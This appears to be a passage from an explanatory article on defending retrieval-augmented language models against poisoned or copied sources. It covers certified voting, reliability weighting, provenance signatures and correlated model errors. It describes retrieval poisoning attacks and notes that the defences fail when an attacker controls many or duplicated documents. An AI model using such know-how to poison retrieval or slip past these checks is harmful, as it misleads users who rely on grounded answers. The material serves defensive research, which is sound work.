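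Xiang and colleagues tested the method with one malicious passage in ten. On 100 short-answer questions about recent news, the keyword version with Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right 71 per cent of the time without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 per cent of the questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever the malicious passage said. This is a guaranteed minimum, and accuracy under real attacks may be much higher. Under two actual attacks, the system was right 72 per cent of the time, and ordinary retrieval only 5 and 16 per cent. The models tested are several generations old, but the guarantee for a majority vote follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model's age.

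The method takes about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It suits questions that a single passage can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need information from several passages to future work.

The guarantee disappears when half the passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues think it realistic to assume only a small number are, because the search engine is trusted and an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. Comparing many sources therefore still depends on trusting the one search engine that ranks them. Their assumption is reasonable for well-covered subjects, but in a data void, the same author may have written every result.

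The guarantee also protects the most common answer even when it is wrong. Of the ten web pages about Saturn's moons, four gave the outdated total of 274 and two gave 285. If an attacker added an eleventh page, 274 would still win because it leads by two votes. A model reading all the pages together might have noticed from their dates that the total was rising, but a model that reads each page separately can't compare them.

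### Weighting passages by reliability

RobustRAG gives every passage the same vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, bring the older idea of truth discovery to retrieval with a method called RA-RAG. Before the system goes into use, it puts a set of test questions to every source and finds the majority answer to each. A source's reliability $w_i$ is the share of its answers that match the majority. The system converts this into a voting weight, where $N$ is the number of sources,

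$$v_i = N w_i - 1$$

and then takes the vote again with the new weights, until they settle. With nine sources, one that matches 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10 per cent of the time gets −0.1. Nobody has to check any facts by hand.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on nine simulated sources, each with documents on about 60 per cent of the questions. Good sources gave correct information 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent. The table shows how often the answers were right with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last column uses the sources' true reliabilities, so it shows the best that weighting could achieve.

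| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG | Majority vote | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 45.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 36.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 20.1% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RobustRAG's poor results are unsurprising, because most of these cases break its assumption that few passages are malicious. More surprisingly, RA-RAG picked out two good sources among seven bad ones.

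It could do so because the bad sources made their errors independently. When a bad source had to give false information, the researchers picked one of nine wrong answers for it at random. Two good sources that both cover a question agree on the truth 81 per cent of the time, while two bad ones agree only about 10 per cent of the time. If the seven bad sources had copied their wrong answers from one another, they would have agreed most of the time, and RA-RAG would probably have rated them as the most reliable, as TruthFinder did with C, D and E. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, because they generated every source independently.

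Hwang and colleagues tested the estimates on real sources, using claims by two politicians that PolitiFact had already rated and posts by a social media account that shares breaking news. The method checked each claim against Google News. It estimated one politician's reliability at 17.5 per cent, when the true figure was 16.5, and the other's at 53.9 per cent, when the true figure was 60.6. Its estimate for the news account was 66.0 per cent instead of 73.8, probably because fewer sources had covered the account's recent posts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that claims about specialised subjects would be harder to check, and that a reliable source might suddenly spread falsehoods, for example after someone hacks its account. A reliable agency would cause the same problem if it were captured.

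Weighting sources can also reduce the computation a system needs. RA-RAG queries sources in order of reliability and stops when four of them have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) takes the reliability of documents into account and offers a guarantee like RobustRAG's. It looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. When several sets are possible, it favours documents that the search engine ranked higher or marked as more reliable. When there are many documents, it draws weighted samples and combines the results. The paper reports better resistance to attacks than earlier methods, with high accuracy when there is no attack. However, copies never contradict one another, so twenty copies of a false report form a large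 consistent set. The guarantee again holds only if the attacker controls a limited number of documents.

A system could also give the model a written description of a publisher instead of a numerical score. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes short notes on an outlet's ownership, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. In early experiments, a popular chatbot denied war crimes after reading Syrian state news, and a note on the outlet's ownership would have given it a reason for doubt. Schlichtkrull reports that such notes improved models' answers on controversial questions. Writing them automatically is harder. From memory, GPT-3.5 reproduced 23 per cent of the facts in human-written notes, and with web search it reproduced 26 per cent. Its notes also tended to omit the owner's other outlets, the most useful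 fact for spotting sources that aren't independent.

### Grouping pages by origin

A system that knew which pages shared an origin could group them and count each group once. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, September 2026) measured how much depends on getting the groups right. A grouping can wrongly split one source into several, so that copies count as corroboration, or merge several independent sources into one, so that real corroboration is lost.

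In one experiment, four open models with up to 8 billion parameters each received evidence for and against a claim. One side's evidence was always 160 words long, and the words and their order stayed the same whether they were presented as one record or four. When the words all came from one source, presenting them as four records instead of one raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When they came from four sources, presenting them as one record instead of four lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

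Some of this effect came from formatting, since four records have more headers and labels than one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every prompt had the same six slots and the same length, and the 160 words filled either one slot or four. The effect was smaller, at 0.6 to 13.3 points. It was positive in all 16 comparisons but clearly above zero in only 12.

It was also less predictable with a simulated marketing campaign. The researchers wrote four texts in different genres that all restated the same facts about an invented product. Presenting them as four records raised the product's chances by 27.4 points with Phi-4-mini, 18.5 with Qwen3-8B and 9.7 with Qwen3-4B, but lowered them by 4.4 with Mistral-7B. The order of the texts mattered even more. For Qwen3-8B, separating four independent reports raised the product's chances by 41 points in one order and lowered them by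 50 in the other.

Even when the sources are grouped correctly, the model may not weigh the groups correctly, so its response to them still has to be measured. When the result must be predictable, the system would do better to count the groups itself, as RA-RAG counts votes, and have the model write up the outcome.

Liu and colleagues supplied the groups of pages themselves, so the experiments don't show how a real system would find them. A real system would need to group pages separately for each claim. Two articles about a flood may take the death toll from the same police statement but rely on different witnesses for how the dam broke, so they count as one source for the death toll and two for the dam.

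The paper also proves that no method can always recover the groups from the text alone. Suppose two newspapers both print the sentence "About 500 people attended the march." Each newspaper may have sent a reporter to count the crowd, or the second may have copied the first. The text is the same either way, so a method that looks only at the text must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Liu and colleagues show that a perfect text-only method exists only if identical text always comes with the same grouping, which is not true on the web.

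Still, shared errors can make copying very likely without proving it, and similar wording is often a good clue. In the simulated campaign, the usual filters for exact and near copies missed every connection between the texts, but a program that compares meaning found them all. The texts followed fixed templates, however, so real campaigns would probably be harder to detect.

### What a signature can add

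A system needs information from outside the text to tell the two marches apart. One possible source is signed provenance, a record of a file's origin that a publisher attaches and signs. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

A camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, combines it with a statement of how the file was made, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint, which won't match the signed one if the file has changed since. The verification software also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on an approved list.

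Digital signing is a good defence against impersonation. Someone who buys a newspaper's expired domain doesn't get its signing key, and readers could reject a fake video attributed to *Le Point* if the magazine signed all its real ones. But a signature shows only who signed a file and whether it has changed since. If the CDC had signed its new page on vaccines and autism, the valid signature would not have shown that the page was accurate.

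Relying on a list of accepted issuers centralises trust again, but only over identities, which is the limited form of central trust that Douceur showed to be necessary. A small newspaper without a certificate would still be at a disadvantage if search engines began to favour signed pages.

Signatures are less useful for detecting copying. Two newspapers can each sign an article based on the same agency report, and both signatures will correctly name different publishers. The C2PA standard allows a file to list its "ingredients", the earlier files that went into it, so the records of two edited pictures could show that they came from one photograph. But this works only if every program that handles the file keeps the record, and a person who wants to hide the copying can leave it out or retype the text. Many websites also remove such data when users upload files, so a file's missing signature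 is weak evidence that it is fake.

### Asking several models

A developer might also ask several models to check a claim and accept it if they agree. This vote has the same weakness as a vote among web pages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time.

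Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, perhaps partly because their training text overlapped. Choosing the best model from each of three companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Treating models as independent when they share errors can substantially understate how often they are wrong. Take two models that are each wrong on 20 per cent of four-option questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong 8 per cent of the time.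 That is still better than the 20 per cent error rate of one model alone, but it is four times the rate the developer might expect. By the formula for correlated sources, adding more models of the same kind would soon stop helping.

Models may be more useful for comparing a claim with documents than for voting from memory. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) has a model split an answer into separate claims and check each one against every document the answer relied on, to find claims that some documents support and others contradict. The model correctly identified whether such a conflict existed in 93 per cent of 2,293 test cases.

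They then gave GPT-5.4 Mini 100 questions on which the documents disagreed. About 51 per cent of the claims in its answers were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the model for a balanced answer reduced this only to 50 per cent. A high figure suggests overconfidence, because the figure falls when an answer acknowledges the disagreement, for example by saying that a treatment works for most patients but not all.

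A second score measures how one-sided the disagreement is by dividing the number of documents that contradict a claim by the number that take either side. If nine documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the score is 0.1. The score is the same if the nine are copies of a single report, even though the evidence is then one source against one. If the system grouped the copies first, the score would be 0.5.
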